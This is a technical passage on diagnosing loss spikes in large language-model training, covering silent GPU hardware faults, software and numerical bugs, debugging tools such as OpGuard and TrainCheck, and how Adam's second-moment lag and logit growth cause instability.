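Attention weights sum to 1, so each column of *dV* must have the same total as the corresponding column of *dO*. The backward pass recomputes the weights using a normalizing factor saved from the forward pass, so if an error occurs in only one of the two passes, the recomputed weights usually no longer sum to 1.

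But if a query was wrong before attention began, both passes use the same wrong query and the totals still match. AEGIS has to catch such an error with its other checks, such as the checksum on the multiplication that produced the query.

The other main method compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. With deterministic settings, both versions should be identical. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. It needs to check only the last result in a chain of operations, because an earlier error would normally change that result too.

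The same GPU produces both versions, so a chip that makes exactly the same error twice passes this check. This may partly explain why every fault AEGIS found was intermittent, whereas some of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs gave wrong results in every replay.

When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves a small part of the calculation and repeats it later. If the new result differs in any bit, AEGIS reports a fault. It does most of this work while a pipeline stage is waiting for numbers from another stage, and reserves a short period at the end of each step for the rest.

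On jobs with around 10,000 GPUs, AEGIS kept the slowdown in training to 0.86%, partly by running the checksums on only a sample of operations. In tests with fuller coverage, the slowdown reached 2.6%. Over a 54-day run, 0.86% is about 11 hours, somewhat more than the 8 hours of stress testing that ByteDance once needed to find faulty machines after a single incident. AEGIS is therefore easiest to justify where silent faults are common or where an undetected one would do serious damage.

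Recomputation found 12 of the 18 incidents in production, and the checksums and related warnings found the other six. Lei and colleagues also ran ten training jobs on each of the eight machines that had been through the vendor tests. AEGIS caught all eight machines, though no single check caught them all. On one machine, wrong numbers appeared in groups of four, in a regular pattern across the output. The team traced them to one matrix unit. Other circuits in the same part of the chip gave correct results from the same inputs.

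AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU in production because the error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. It also issued 21 weaker warnings when one rank's checksum error was far larger than those of its peers. Eleven of these warnings were for GPUs that the team confirmed were faulty, and six were for a single GPU that passed every offline test.

### Memory and network links

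A normal ECC count doesn't rule out faulty memory. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the corruption in their cases because ECC protects it, but Lei and colleagues found a GPU that stored a number during the forward pass and read it back during the backward pass with one bit flipped, and ECC reported no error. ECC is meant to handle a single flipped bit, so the protection itself may have failed. Computing circuits are still the likelier source, since the other seven machines had faults there.

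Network links are a less likely source of the fault. Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication, perhaps because the links have several layers of error checking. Kambli suggests searching the system logs for ECC errors on the links between GPUs, especially errors that coincide with heavy communication, but warns that these errors alone don't confirm silent corruption.

### Google's approach

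Google has used deterministic replay to find faulty chips since its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) describes combining it with tests on idle machines and keeping spare machines ready to take over. According to *Gemini 2.5*, finding the faulty machine could still take many hours on earlier large runs. The newer system also compares checksums of intermediate results from each device when it replays a suspicious step, and it usually finds a chip with intermittent errors within a few minutes.

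Removing part of the cluster is also quick. After a local hardware failure, the job loses tens of seconds, then runs at about 97% of its normal speed while that part recovers. This makes it practical to remove suspect hardware before diagnosing the exact fault. However, the replay starts only when a measurement looks suspicious, so an error too small to affect those measurements would go unnoticed.

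Google has since moved some of the checking into the chip. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes two additions to Ironwood, a recent TPU. The first is a built-in matrix unit test, which Google runs during manufacturing, before deployment and while the chip is in service. The second uses spare capacity to repeat randomly selected operations in the vector unit, which handles work other than matrix multiplication.

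The vector unit has many parallel lanes, and the chip repeats the work of odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones. Because the repeat runs on a different lane, this check can catch a lane that makes the same error every time, which AEGIS's recomputation can't. The repeats don't slow the program down, so they should be less likely than heavy logging to change the chip's workload and hide a fault. In Google's data centres, the check has repeatedly found defective chips that had passed every other test.

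## Finding a software or numerical bug

If a spike returns on machines that have passed every test, the next step is to check the code. For *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 errors with known causes that had spoiled a training job without stopping it. About a third came from the user's own program and another third from the training framework, the library that runs the job. Hardware and drivers caused 12%. Most of the reports came from public issue trackers, and few people who post there train on thousands of GPUs, so the hardware share may be higher in large runs.

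### Copies that drift apart

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes a 176-billion-parameter language model trained over three and a half months in 2022. Tensor parallelism split BLOOM's large weight matrices across GPUs, but every GPU kept a complete copy of the normalization layers because they hold less than 1% of the weights. All the copies should receive the same update at every step.

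Jiang and colleagues explain that the optimizer in the DeepSpeed library clipped the gradients of these unsplit layers only on the first GPU. The other GPUs updated their copies with the unclipped gradient, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy stayed normal, probably because each GPU kept training with its own copy and the rest of the model adapted to it. The damage appears when engineers merge the pieces into one file, which holds only one copy of each layer.

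Nobody noticed the mismatch for 10 days, and the engineers found it by luck while investigating another error. Ten days on BLOOM's 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 9% of the whole run. Jiang and colleagues say in one place that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days, and in another that merging the copies and limiting the damage took 9.

The harm grows as training continues. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

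Comparing weights between data-parallel copies of the model, as Poolside does, would have missed this bug. Every copy had the same mismatch, so the hashes of their weights would have matched. To catch it, the check also has to compare the unsplit layers within each tensor-parallel group. DeepSpeed's developers appear to have fixed the bug in a revision of the optimizer that lists clipping on all tensor-parallel ranks among its changes.

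### Wrong seeds and wrong scale

Hugging Face's engineers described another tensor-parallel bug, in their 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. Before training, each GPU fills its slice of every weight matrix with random numbers. The GPUs all used the same random seed, so slices that should have been independent started out identical. At first, the GPUs were computing the same thing, which left part of the model redundant.

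The loss fell smoothly, so the team became suspicious only after about a trillion tokens, when the model was doing worse on benchmarks than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. They traced the bug to tensor parallelism by training a smaller model with and without it and finding that the loss was higher with it. They fixed the bug by giving each rank its own seed, but had to restart the run from the beginning.

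Parallel code can also scale a gradient incorrectly, for example by adding the gradients of eight groups instead of averaging them. Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the weights may train almost normally. But a healthy gradient norm of 0.5 becomes 4, so with a limit of 1, the gradient is clipped at every step. An engineer who saw this in the log would probably suspect an unstable optimizer.

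### One bug with many symptoms

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers had several unsolved problems that looked unrelated. They later described the search in a recorded conversation. Deciphr AI's notes on the recording, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quote them as saying that the team voted on the most likely cause and that the real one got the fewest votes. It was in PyTorch's code for adding up a list of numbers, a function that Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies as `torch.sum`.

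Ranking it last was reasonable, because with so many people using that function, someone should have found any serious bug. But a function can have several code paths. According to quotations Lockwood collected from the recording, OpenAI mostly used kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, and fell back on PyTorch's own operations only in corner cases. One of those cases led to a path that few other users reach. The resulting crash came once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss.

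An engineer found the bug by reading through the code paths. Correcting one line fixed all the outstanding problems.

*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a summary of the same conversation, adds that the bug depended on the data and caused illegal memory accesses. That would explain the variety of symptoms. If a kernel computes an address outside the program's memory, the program crashes. If the address belongs to another array, the kernel reads a wrong number or overwrites one that an unrelated part of the model needs.

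A team with several odd symptoms should therefore give extra weight to any cause that would explain all of them. Suppose four symptoms each have a separate bug, and each bug had a 10% chance of being in the code. The chance of having all four bugs is 1 in 10,000. A single bug that explains all four symptoms, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the code, is still ten times as likely.

Memory errors are hard to trace. *Triton-San* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds that Python programmers can introduce into GPU code: reading or writing outside an array, using memory before anything has been stored in it, and races. According to the paper, few tools help find the cause. Error messages may also name an unrelated kernel, because the main program sends work to the GPU and moves on without waiting, as Kaichao You explains in *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To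 The Source Code*.

An out-of-bounds write can also look like a hardware fault. One such write set off AEGIS's alarm at ByteDance. If Lei and colleagues had relied on the alarm alone, they would have removed a healthy GPU and left the bug in place.

### Sums that stop growing

Some numerical bugs involve no wrong address or missing step, only too few digits. Take a program that adds 10,000 ones in FP16, one at a time. FP16 represents every whole number up to 2,048, but above that the gap between neighbouring values is 2. The exact value of 2,048 + 1 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. Standard rounding sends a tie to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which here is 2,048:

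$$2048 + 1 = 2049 \;\longrightarrow\; 2048$$

The next addition starts from 2,048 again, so the sum stops growing. BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits, so its sum stops at 256.

| Format | Adding one at a time | Adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 256 | 9,984 |
| FP16 | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| FP32 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Adding in pairs avoids most of the error because the two numbers in each addition are similar in size. FP32 has the same problem, but a running sum of ones stops growing only when it reaches about 16.8 million.

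Suppose 1,024 ranks have almost the same value for one gradient entry, and the software adds these values one at a time in BF16. The sum stops growing somewhere between 256 and 512 times that value, so the average comes out at a quarter to a half of its true size. Entries whose signs differ across ranks are affected much less, because positive and negative contributions keep the running sum small. The bug therefore weakens the parts of the gradient that are consistent across the whole batch. A test on 8 GPUs would not reveal the bug, because a sum of eight similar values never gets large enough to stop growing.

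The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that an unnamed person told him a bug of this kind slowed the original training of GPT-4, which combined gradients across GPUs in FP16. In his version of the example, the sum sticks at 1,024, which is too early for FP16. But the mechanism is real, and it explains why *K2-Horizon* sums its gradients in FP32.

### Testing the code

Engineers can start by comparing the training program with a small implementation they trust, ideally a simple program on one GPU. They load the same weights into both programs, feed them the same batch, and compare the loss, then each layer's results. The bug is probably in or just before the first layer where the two clearly disagree.

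Two correct programs can round differently, so it is hard to decide what counts as clear disagreement. The tool TTrace measures how much rounding normally changes each result and flags only larger differences. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 20 failures from ByteDance's training jobs. Only 4 could run on a single GPU, so the team gave TTrace a multi-GPU reference for the other 16. TTrace flagged 11 of the 20 and on average narrowed the search to about 7 modules containing 46 kernels. It missed failures in which only a few numbers were wrong.

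Zhou and colleagues built a competing tool, OpGuard, which requires exact agreement. It compares the suspect run with a reference run, which may use older code or a different kernel. Both runs use settings much like those for a deterministic replay. OpGuard then records a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each operation, such as an attention block, and reports the first place where the two runs differ. These are some of the cases:

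| Symptom | Cause | Time by hand | Time with OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss diverges after about 3,080 steps | Race in the embedding layer's backward pass | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Attention gradients drift | Kernel doesn't wait for earlier work to finish | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| Training differs after a restart | Code overwrites the optimizer's step variable | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Tokens go to the wrong experts | Mismatched histogram bins | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
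| Two arrays have incompatible shapes | Silent corruption on a chip | 14 days | 30 minutes |

The times make OpGuard look faster than it is, because they are engineers' estimates of how long it took to read and confirm the result and leave out the two runs needed to produce it. In its usual mode, OpGuard makes training take 1.25 to 1.45 times as long. Even so, saving several days of engineers' work would usually justify a short replay.

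The embedding bug, which had been in PyTorch for seven years, shows why exact comparison helps. The job used about a thousand GPUs, and a few wrong numbers on one of them changed the loss by only 0.00001 at first. Engineers spent five days changing settings and swapping kernels. They concentrated on the step where the symptom appeared, but the error had happened in the backward pass of the step before.

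The reference can also be an earlier version of the same code. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) maintains its own variant of a training library and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, it runs 50 deterministic steps and checks that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory match a baseline exactly. If they don't, the engineers bisect the changes by testing the version halfway between the last one known to be good and the first one known to be bad, then repeating with the half that contains the error. This finds one bad change among 64 in six tests.

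Without a matching reference, the next step is to change one parallel dimension at a time, usually with a smaller model that fits on fewer GPUs. If the problem disappears without tensor parallelism, the bug is probably in the seeds, the unsplit layers or the code that joins the slices. Removing data parallelism tests gradient averaging and batch splitting. Removing pipeline parallelism tests the hand-over between stages and any weights that two stages share.

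A new layout also changes the rounding, so engineers need a few runs with different seeds to learn how much results normally differ. When one of its fine-tuned models began assigning lower probability to text it had memorized, the software company Resolve AI listed seven possible causes, including the parallel layout, the number format and the way it saved checkpoints, and varied them one at a time.

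To test for a numerical bug, engineers can replay the spike with part of the model in FP32. If the spike disappears, they replay it with only half of those modules in FP32, and keep halving to narrow down the source. If one of 64 modules is at fault, this takes about six more replays. This method should find a rounding bias like the one Qiu and Yao found in flash attention.

Any change in rounding can make a spike disappear by chance, so engineers should also raise the precision of a module they don't suspect, as a control. If the spike disappears then too, the first result is weak evidence against the suspected module. Even if the spike remains in the control, rounding in the suspected module may not be the only cause. The instability that Chen and colleagues traced to rounding in the output layer also depended on Adam.

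### How TrainCheck infers its rules

The last test is to check invariants, which are rules that hold at every step of a correct run. For example, layers that aren't split across GPUs should be identical on every GPU. Writing these rules by hand takes a lot of work, and they go out of date as the libraries change. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that infers them from programs known to work.

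TrainCheck records which functions a program calls and how its weights change. It then looks for several kinds of relation, such as two values staying equal, one call always happening inside another, or calls coming in a fixed order. To save space, it stores a hash of each array in place of the numbers. A simplified record from a healthy run looks like this:

| Record | Weights | Tensor-parallel rank | Split across GPUs? | On a GPU? | Hash |
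|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normalization layer | 0 | No | Yes | 411977 |
| B | Normalization layer | 1 | No | Yes | 411977 |
| C | Feed-forward layer | 1 | Yes | Yes | 650462 |

1. TrainCheck sees that A and B have equal hashes and guesses that weights are always equal.
2. It tests the guess on every pair. A and B pass, while A and C fail, and so do B and C.
3. It lists what is true of the passing pair: neither array is split, the ranks differ, and both arrays are on a GPU.
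4. It drops the last condition, because that is also true of the failing pairs.
5. The remaining conditions separate the passing pair from the failing ones, so the rule becomes: weights that aren't split must be equal on different tensor-parallel ranks.

TrainCheck discards a guess if no set of conditions separates the passing pairs from the failing ones, but not merely because most pairs fail. In the real trace, 38 pairs violated the unconditional version of this rule for every one that satisfied it, so an ordinary statistical filter would have rejected the rule.

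A run on two GPUs was enough to infer the rule. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug, it took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third. Overall, they tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors:

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient norm | 2 |
| Existing tools that check the shapes of arrays | 1 |

TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors, each within one step of its first effect. It missed a miscounted number of training steps and a fault confined to the code that saves checkpoints. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 of the detected errors and came close for the other 8. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the loss alarms, because the test set consisted of silent errors, which people collect because the usual charts don't reveal them.

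False alarms are manageable but not negligible. When rules were inferred from five or six example programs, the false positive rate stayed below 2%. In one investigation, rules from a single, quite different program produced 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Most of the real ones pointed to the optimizer holding an outdated set of weights, which kept the model from learning.

TrainCheck slows most realistic jobs by less than 2%, but it can't inspect compiled code or kernels written in lower-level languages, such as flash attention. Its hashes show whether two arrays differ but not by how much. It would therefore be a poor tool for finding a sum computed in too low a precision or a race condition inside a kernel. Finding those bugs requires a numerical comparison or a replay.

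### Telling a bug from a faulty chip

A bug generally recurs when the same code runs on a different machine, while a hardware fault occurs only on the faulty machine. Rerunning the job on healthy hardware is therefore usually enough to tell them apart, but several kinds of failure can make the result misleading.

A bug that depends on the data can look like a faulty GPU. In the embedding case, PyTorch used the faulty kernel only for inputs of at most 3,072 tokens, and the race produced wrong numbers only for rare token patterns. These first appeared on a single GPU. An engineer who moved that GPU's work to another machine but gave it different text might have seen no error and blamed the hardware. The test is valid only if the new machine receives exactly the same inputs.

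One machine may also trigger a race more often than another merely because it runs slightly slower. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracer that forced each GPU to finish its current work before continuing, 4 of their 20 bugs stopped appearing.

The opposite mistake, blaming software for a hardware fault, happens when a chip fails in only one kernel. Of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined, three had faults in flash attention and one in a normalization routine. If an engineer replaces that kernel with another version and the errors stop, the old kernel appears to have a bug, although it works on every other chip. In the array-shape case at ByteDance, a chip changed one bit and sent a token to the wrong group of experts. About 30 operations later, this produced an array-shape error that looked like an ordinary programming mistake, and engineers spent 14 days on it.

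To avoid both mistakes, engineers can save the inputs of the suspect operation and run two different kernels on two machines, repeating each combination many times:

| Where the result is wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Suspect kernel on both machines, other kernel on neither | Bug in the suspect kernel |
| Suspect kernel on the suspect machine only | Chip fault that affects one kernel, or a race that depends on that machine's timing |
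| Both kernels on the suspect machine only | Broader hardware fault |
| Both kernels on both machines | Damaged inputs, or a bug that the kernels share |
| Nowhere | Rare fault or race, or an error elsewhere in the program |

For the case in the second row, stress-testing the suspect kernel on several healthy machines can help. If even one of them produces a wrong result, a race condition becomes the better explanation.

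Running the whole job on fewer machines is a weaker test. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on 1,024 machines that disappeared when engineers replayed the job on 512. The smaller replay had left out the faulty machine, which made the failure look like a bug that appears only at large scale.

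## Finding an optimizer or learning-rate cause

Once an engineer has ruled out the machines, the data and the code, only the optimizer remains. This explanation still needs evidence, because lowering the learning rate often removes a spike whatever caused it. A correctly working optimizer produces spikes in only a few known ways, and most of them leave traces before the loss rises.

### The longest stable step

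In the valley example earlier, plain gradient steps are stable only if the curvature *c* is below 2/η. A real model has billions of directions with different curvatures, and the one with the highest curvature sets the limit. The loss can keep falling for a while even as the weights bounce more and more widely across one narrow valley, because they still make progress in other directions.

Adam divides each gradient by √*v*, so η/√*v* takes the place of η. Momentum raises the limit, because a weight that bounces from wall to wall has gradients of alternating sign, which partly cancel in the running average. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, derive the condition for stability as

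$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{v}} < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With β₁ = 0.9, the factor (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) is 19, so training becomes unstable when η*c*/√*v* exceeds 38. In an experiment with Adam on a single-weight loss, *L*(θ) = ½θ², where the curvature *c* is 1, η/√*v* reached about 38 just before each spike, whatever the learning rate.

When training goes well, the gradients shrink and √*v* shrinks with them. This raises the ratio, and Adam takes longer steps relative to the gradient. The curvature of this loss is the same everywhere, so the spikes can't come from the weights entering a more sharply curved region, a common explanation for spikes in neural networks.

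Crossing the limit produces a spike when *v* responds too slowly to the growing gradients. If *v* responds quickly, it rises with them and shortens the steps, so the weight only oscillates. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the weight became unstable at step 782 and its gradient began to grow, but *v* kept shrinking until step 845 because each new squared gradient made up only 1% of the average. During those 63 steps √*v* fell by about 27%, which made the steps 37% longer when shorter ones were needed. The gradients eventually became large enough to raise *v*, and the loss recovered. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the same loss oscillated without spiking.

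### One gradient a hundred times too large

The lag also matters when a gradient jumps suddenly. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so both of Adam's averages are 1 and the weight moves by η at each step. Then a gradient of 100 arrives. With β₁ = 0.9, the average gradient becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The update depends on β₂:

| | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| New *v* | 0.999 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11 | 0.95 + 0.05 × 10,000 ≈ 501 |
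| √*v* | 3.3 | 22.4 |
| Update on this step | 3.3η | 0.5η |
| Total movement due to the large gradient | about 30η | about 6η |

With β₂ = 0.999, the weight moves more than three times as far as usual, and momentum carries it further over the next few dozen steps. With β₂ = 0.95, the first update is half the usual size. Many large language models now use 0.95 or lower.

Every number in the table would be the same if a faulty chip had multiplied the gradient by 100, so you can't tell from an oversized update whether the gradient was correct.

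Gradient clipping helps only if the jump affects much of the model. If every gradient grows a hundredfold, the norm rises from 0.5 to 50, and clipping at 1 leaves the gradients only twice their usual size. But if the gradients grow a hundredfold only in a layer where they are normally tiny, the norm hardly changes and clipping does nothing, so the layers with the smallest gradients are the least protected.

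### Evidence that Adam causes spikes

Molybog and colleagues found such layers in Meta's 546-billion-parameter model. The early layers had learned useful features, and their gradients had become tiny. In four of these layers, the gradient norm was below ε = 10⁻⁸, the constant that Adam adds to √*v*. At that size, ε largely determines the update. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ moves a weight by only 0.09η, compared with 0.91η for a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷.

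In their account, these layers almost stop changing, so each large batch gives them nearly the same gradient as the last, while the rest of the model keeps changing. Eventually some batch produces a much larger gradient in the early layers, ε no longer keeps the updates small, and most of the weights there move by nearly a full learning rate at once. This makes the next gradient larger still, and the team compares the process to a chain reaction.

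Logs from the spikes that Molybog and colleagues examined fit this account. The early layers' gradients grew one step before the loss did. In some layers, the distribution of updates had one peak at positive values and another at negative values, instead of the usual single bell shape. The team found no such layers in its 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, which had no spikes.

Under this theory, skipping a batch removes the trigger but leaves the early layers in the same state, so a later batch may set off another spike. In these runs, skipping worked well only earlier in training. All of the runs already used β₂ = 0.95, so a low β₂ doesn't rule out the optimizer as the cause. The theory doesn't explain why the loss sometimes failed to recover.

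In the same year, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, tested whether an outdated second moment predicts a spike. They trained models that match images with captions, and computed this ratio for each layer:

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{g_t^2}{v_t}\right)}$$

The ratio is close to 1 when *v* is up to date and rises when the gradients outgrow it. In the layer that first processes the image, the ratio jumped one to eight steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes. The team estimates a 1% probability of such a close match by chance. Other layers did not predict spikes this way. Larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates all produced more spikes, while lowering β₂ removed them. However, these runs did not use gradient clipping, which most large language-model runs use.

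The ratio makes a good alarm if its threshold suits β₂. Because *v* includes the new squared gradient with a weight of 1 − β₂, the ratio cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β₂). This limit is 31.6 for β₂ = 0.999 and 4.5 for β₂ = 0.95, a typical value for language-model runs, where an alarm set at 10 would never go off. A corrupted gradient also raises the ratio, so a high value doesn't rule out a hardware fault.

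Bai and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in language models. A 10-million-parameter model had seven spikes. Before each one, the second moments in its embedding and attention-value weights decayed by a factor of about 0.999 per step, the value of β₂, which means new gradients were adding almost nothing to them. They also measured the curvature in the direction of the gradient, because the loss rises only if it curves steeply along the step itself. At all seven spikes, this curvature stayed above the stability limit for at least three steps in a row.

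In a 187-million-parameter model, lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent. Measuring the curvature takes a lot of compute in models much larger than that, and the team's proofs cover only a single weight. *K2-V2* also names lag in Adam's averages as a common cause of spikes in large models, but nobody has measured the curvature in a model that large.

The two theories imply opposite changes to ε. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it so that the early layers don't stall. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1, which limits how large a step can become when √*v* shrinks. In their work on *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues produced spikes by lowering ε. Both theories could be right about different models. Restarting from the same checkpoint with a smaller ε would help to tell which one applies. Spikes should become less frequent if stalled early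 layers cause them, but stay at least as frequent as before if the cause is a shrinking second moment.

Sakip and colleagues saw loss spikes when their software increased the batch size during training, in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The loss recovered within a few steps each time. Each doubling of the batch also multiplied the learning rate by √2, a 41% increase. The researchers attribute the spikes to a second moment that still reflected the old gradients, but they did not test this. A larger batch averages out more noise and usually makes the gradients smaller, so an outdated second moment should be too large and shorten the steps. The sudden increase in the learning rate is a simpler explanation. If a spike starts exactly when the schedule changes a setting, engineers should suspect that setting before they suspect a chip.

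### Growing logits

Some instabilities develop more slowly, as logits grow over hundreds or thousands of steps. An attention logit is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights that produce both quadruples the logit. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. Doubling the weights raises the logits to 8 and 4, and the split becomes 98% and 2%. Doubling them again raises the logits to 32 and 16, and the second token gets about a ten-millionth of the attention. The gradient through the softmax has then almost vanished, so if the attention is on the wrong token, training can hardly correct it.

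Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. Larger models failed at lower learning rates, so a setting that works in a small test can still break the full-size run. The remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. A change of this kind also stabilized Marin's 32-billion-parameter run.

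Attention logits can also give early warning of instability. Researchers extrapolated the growth of these logits across model sizes and predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it became unstable as predicted.

Output logits can also drift far from zero. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative towards the end of training. Google's PaLM team introduced the usual remedy, called z-loss, which adds a penalty to the loss:

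$$10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. If log *Z* is −10, the penalty is 0.01, but at −100 it is 1, about as large as a well-trained model's ordinary loss. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also helped in the larger models.

### How a harmless drift destroys a run

Output logits can drift because of Adam, and Chen and colleagues studied how that drift leads to a failure. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The gradient for each logit is its probability, minus 1 for the correct token:

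$$(0.7,\; -0.8,\; 0.1), \qquad 0.7 - 0.8 + 0.1 = 0$$

A plain gradient step therefore leaves the average logit unchanged. Suppose the third token is rare, with √*v* = 0.1, while the other two have √*v* = 1. If we ignore momentum and treat the logits as the weights, Adam divides the gradients by √*v* to get 0.7, −0.8 and 1.0. These add up to 0.9, so the step lowers the average logit by 0.3η. Over many steps, such changes can accumulate into a large drift.

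In exact arithmetic, the drift doesn't affect the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between logits. It doesn't change the gradient for the earlier layers either, because the shared part of the logits contributes to that gradient in proportion to the sum of the three gradients above, which is zero.

In BF16, as in the earlier example, a large enough drift rounds different logits to the same number. Softmax routines usually subtract the largest logit before taking exponentials, but by then the difference is gone. Rounding does more harm when the average logit is large compared with the spread around it. With an average of 1,000, neighbouring BF16 values are 4 apart, so a spread of about 5 is almost lost.

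Chen and colleagues measured this error during training by recomputing the logits in FP32 from the same inputs to the last layer. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. They call these failures time-bomb spikes because a run can look healthy for most of its length and then fail permanently. Two 404-million-parameter models with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the model with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss rose until the end. Both models had trained on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the usual compute-optimal amount for their size.

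The precision experiment described earlier tested whether rounding was necessary for the failure. The team trained each model on 16 billion tokens. They counted a run as failed if, for three consecutive evaluations in the second half of training, its loss on held-out data was at least 0.01 above its best value. The table shows how many of five random seeds failed. Empty cells are combinations without results.

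| Last layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 calculation and storage | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BF16 calculation, FP32 storage | | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| FP32 calculation and storage | | | | | 0 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs did not fail. This is strong evidence that logit growth alone was not enough to cause the failure and that rounding in the last layer was also necessary. The experiment changed only one variable and was repeated with five seeds, which engineers can rarely do in a large run.

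Three different remedies also prevented the failure: z-loss, subtracting the average output weights after every step, and replacing Adam in the last layer with gradient descent with momentum. All three kept the rounding error small.

A remedy can also delay the failure without preventing it. Chen and colleagues tested a corrected softmax that avoids a different rounding error, one in the gradient of the loss. With FP32 storage, none of the five runs failed, although the logits and their rounding error continued to grow. With BF16 storage, all five still failed, but later. If a test run ends too soon, a remedy that only delays the failure can appear to prevent it.

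### Masking tokens and skipping batches

Chen and colleagues also studied sudden loss spikes that recover. These appeared in models whose normalization layers had no adjustable scaling factors. Adding those factors to a 162-million-parameter model removed the spikes in all five seeds, with every other setting unchanged.

A few tokens accounted for most of the jump in the loss. The worst case involved the rare word "Commandery", split into "Command" and "ery". After "Command", the model gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on "ery" was 610. When the team replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on "ery" fell to 12.7. The passage also lacked a space between two sentences, so an engineer inspecting the batch could easily have blamed messy data.

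The two tests described earlier, masking 0.2% of tokens and skipping batches, both targeted such text. In the skipping test, the software rejected any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored the optimizer's averages from one or two steps earlier. The average output logit kept swinging, and new spikes followed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instability was in the weights and the optimizer's state, and that the text only revealed it.

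### Tests from the same checkpoint

To test the optimizer in a real run, engineers first need a replay in which the spike returns with the original settings. They can then change one setting at a time:

| Test | Result that points to the optimizer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate | The spike disappears and stays away | Shorter steps may hide a faulty chip or the effect of a bad batch |
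| Lower β₂ | The spike disappears at the same learning rate | The smaller update may hide a corrupted or unusual gradient |
| Raise precision in one layer | The spike remains, so rounding in that layer isn't necessary | Rounding elsewhere, or any of the other causes |
| Compare the logs before the spike | Logits or the second-moment ratio change before the loss | A chip or bug that has been damaging the run for some time |
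| Train a small model at a higher learning rate | The same warning signs and failure appear on healthy machines | The large run's spike may still have had another cause |

Instability that worsens as the learning rate rises is stronger evidence of a learning-rate cause than a single run that succeeds at a lower rate. In *KiteNorm* (2026), a standard 1.3-billion-parameter model spiked at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 and diverged at 0.005. A random hardware fault wouldn't by itself produce this pattern, although a higher rate can make the fault's effects more visible. Lowering the rate also has drawbacks as a permanent fix. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that a much lower rate prevented the spikes in MIST but slowed training and left the final loss higher.

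Engineers need to watch the run long enough after lowering the learning rate. Halving it doubles the room before the stability limit, but if a layer's gradients are negligible, √*v* keeps shrinking and uses up that room. With β₂ = 0.95, √*v* halves in 27 steps. With β₂ = 0.999, it takes nearly 1,400, so a test that ends after 100 steps may miss a spike that the lower rate only postponed.

Lowering β₂ is a more specific test because it changes how quickly *v* responds without changing the learning rate. The checkpoint still contains a *v* built up under the old setting, so the restart has to begin some way before the spike. With β₂ at 0.95, the old average falls to 5% of its original weight after about 60 steps. If the spike disappears, that still doesn't rule out a hardware fault, because faulty machines did more visible damage at a β₂ of 0.999 than at 0.95, as described earlier.

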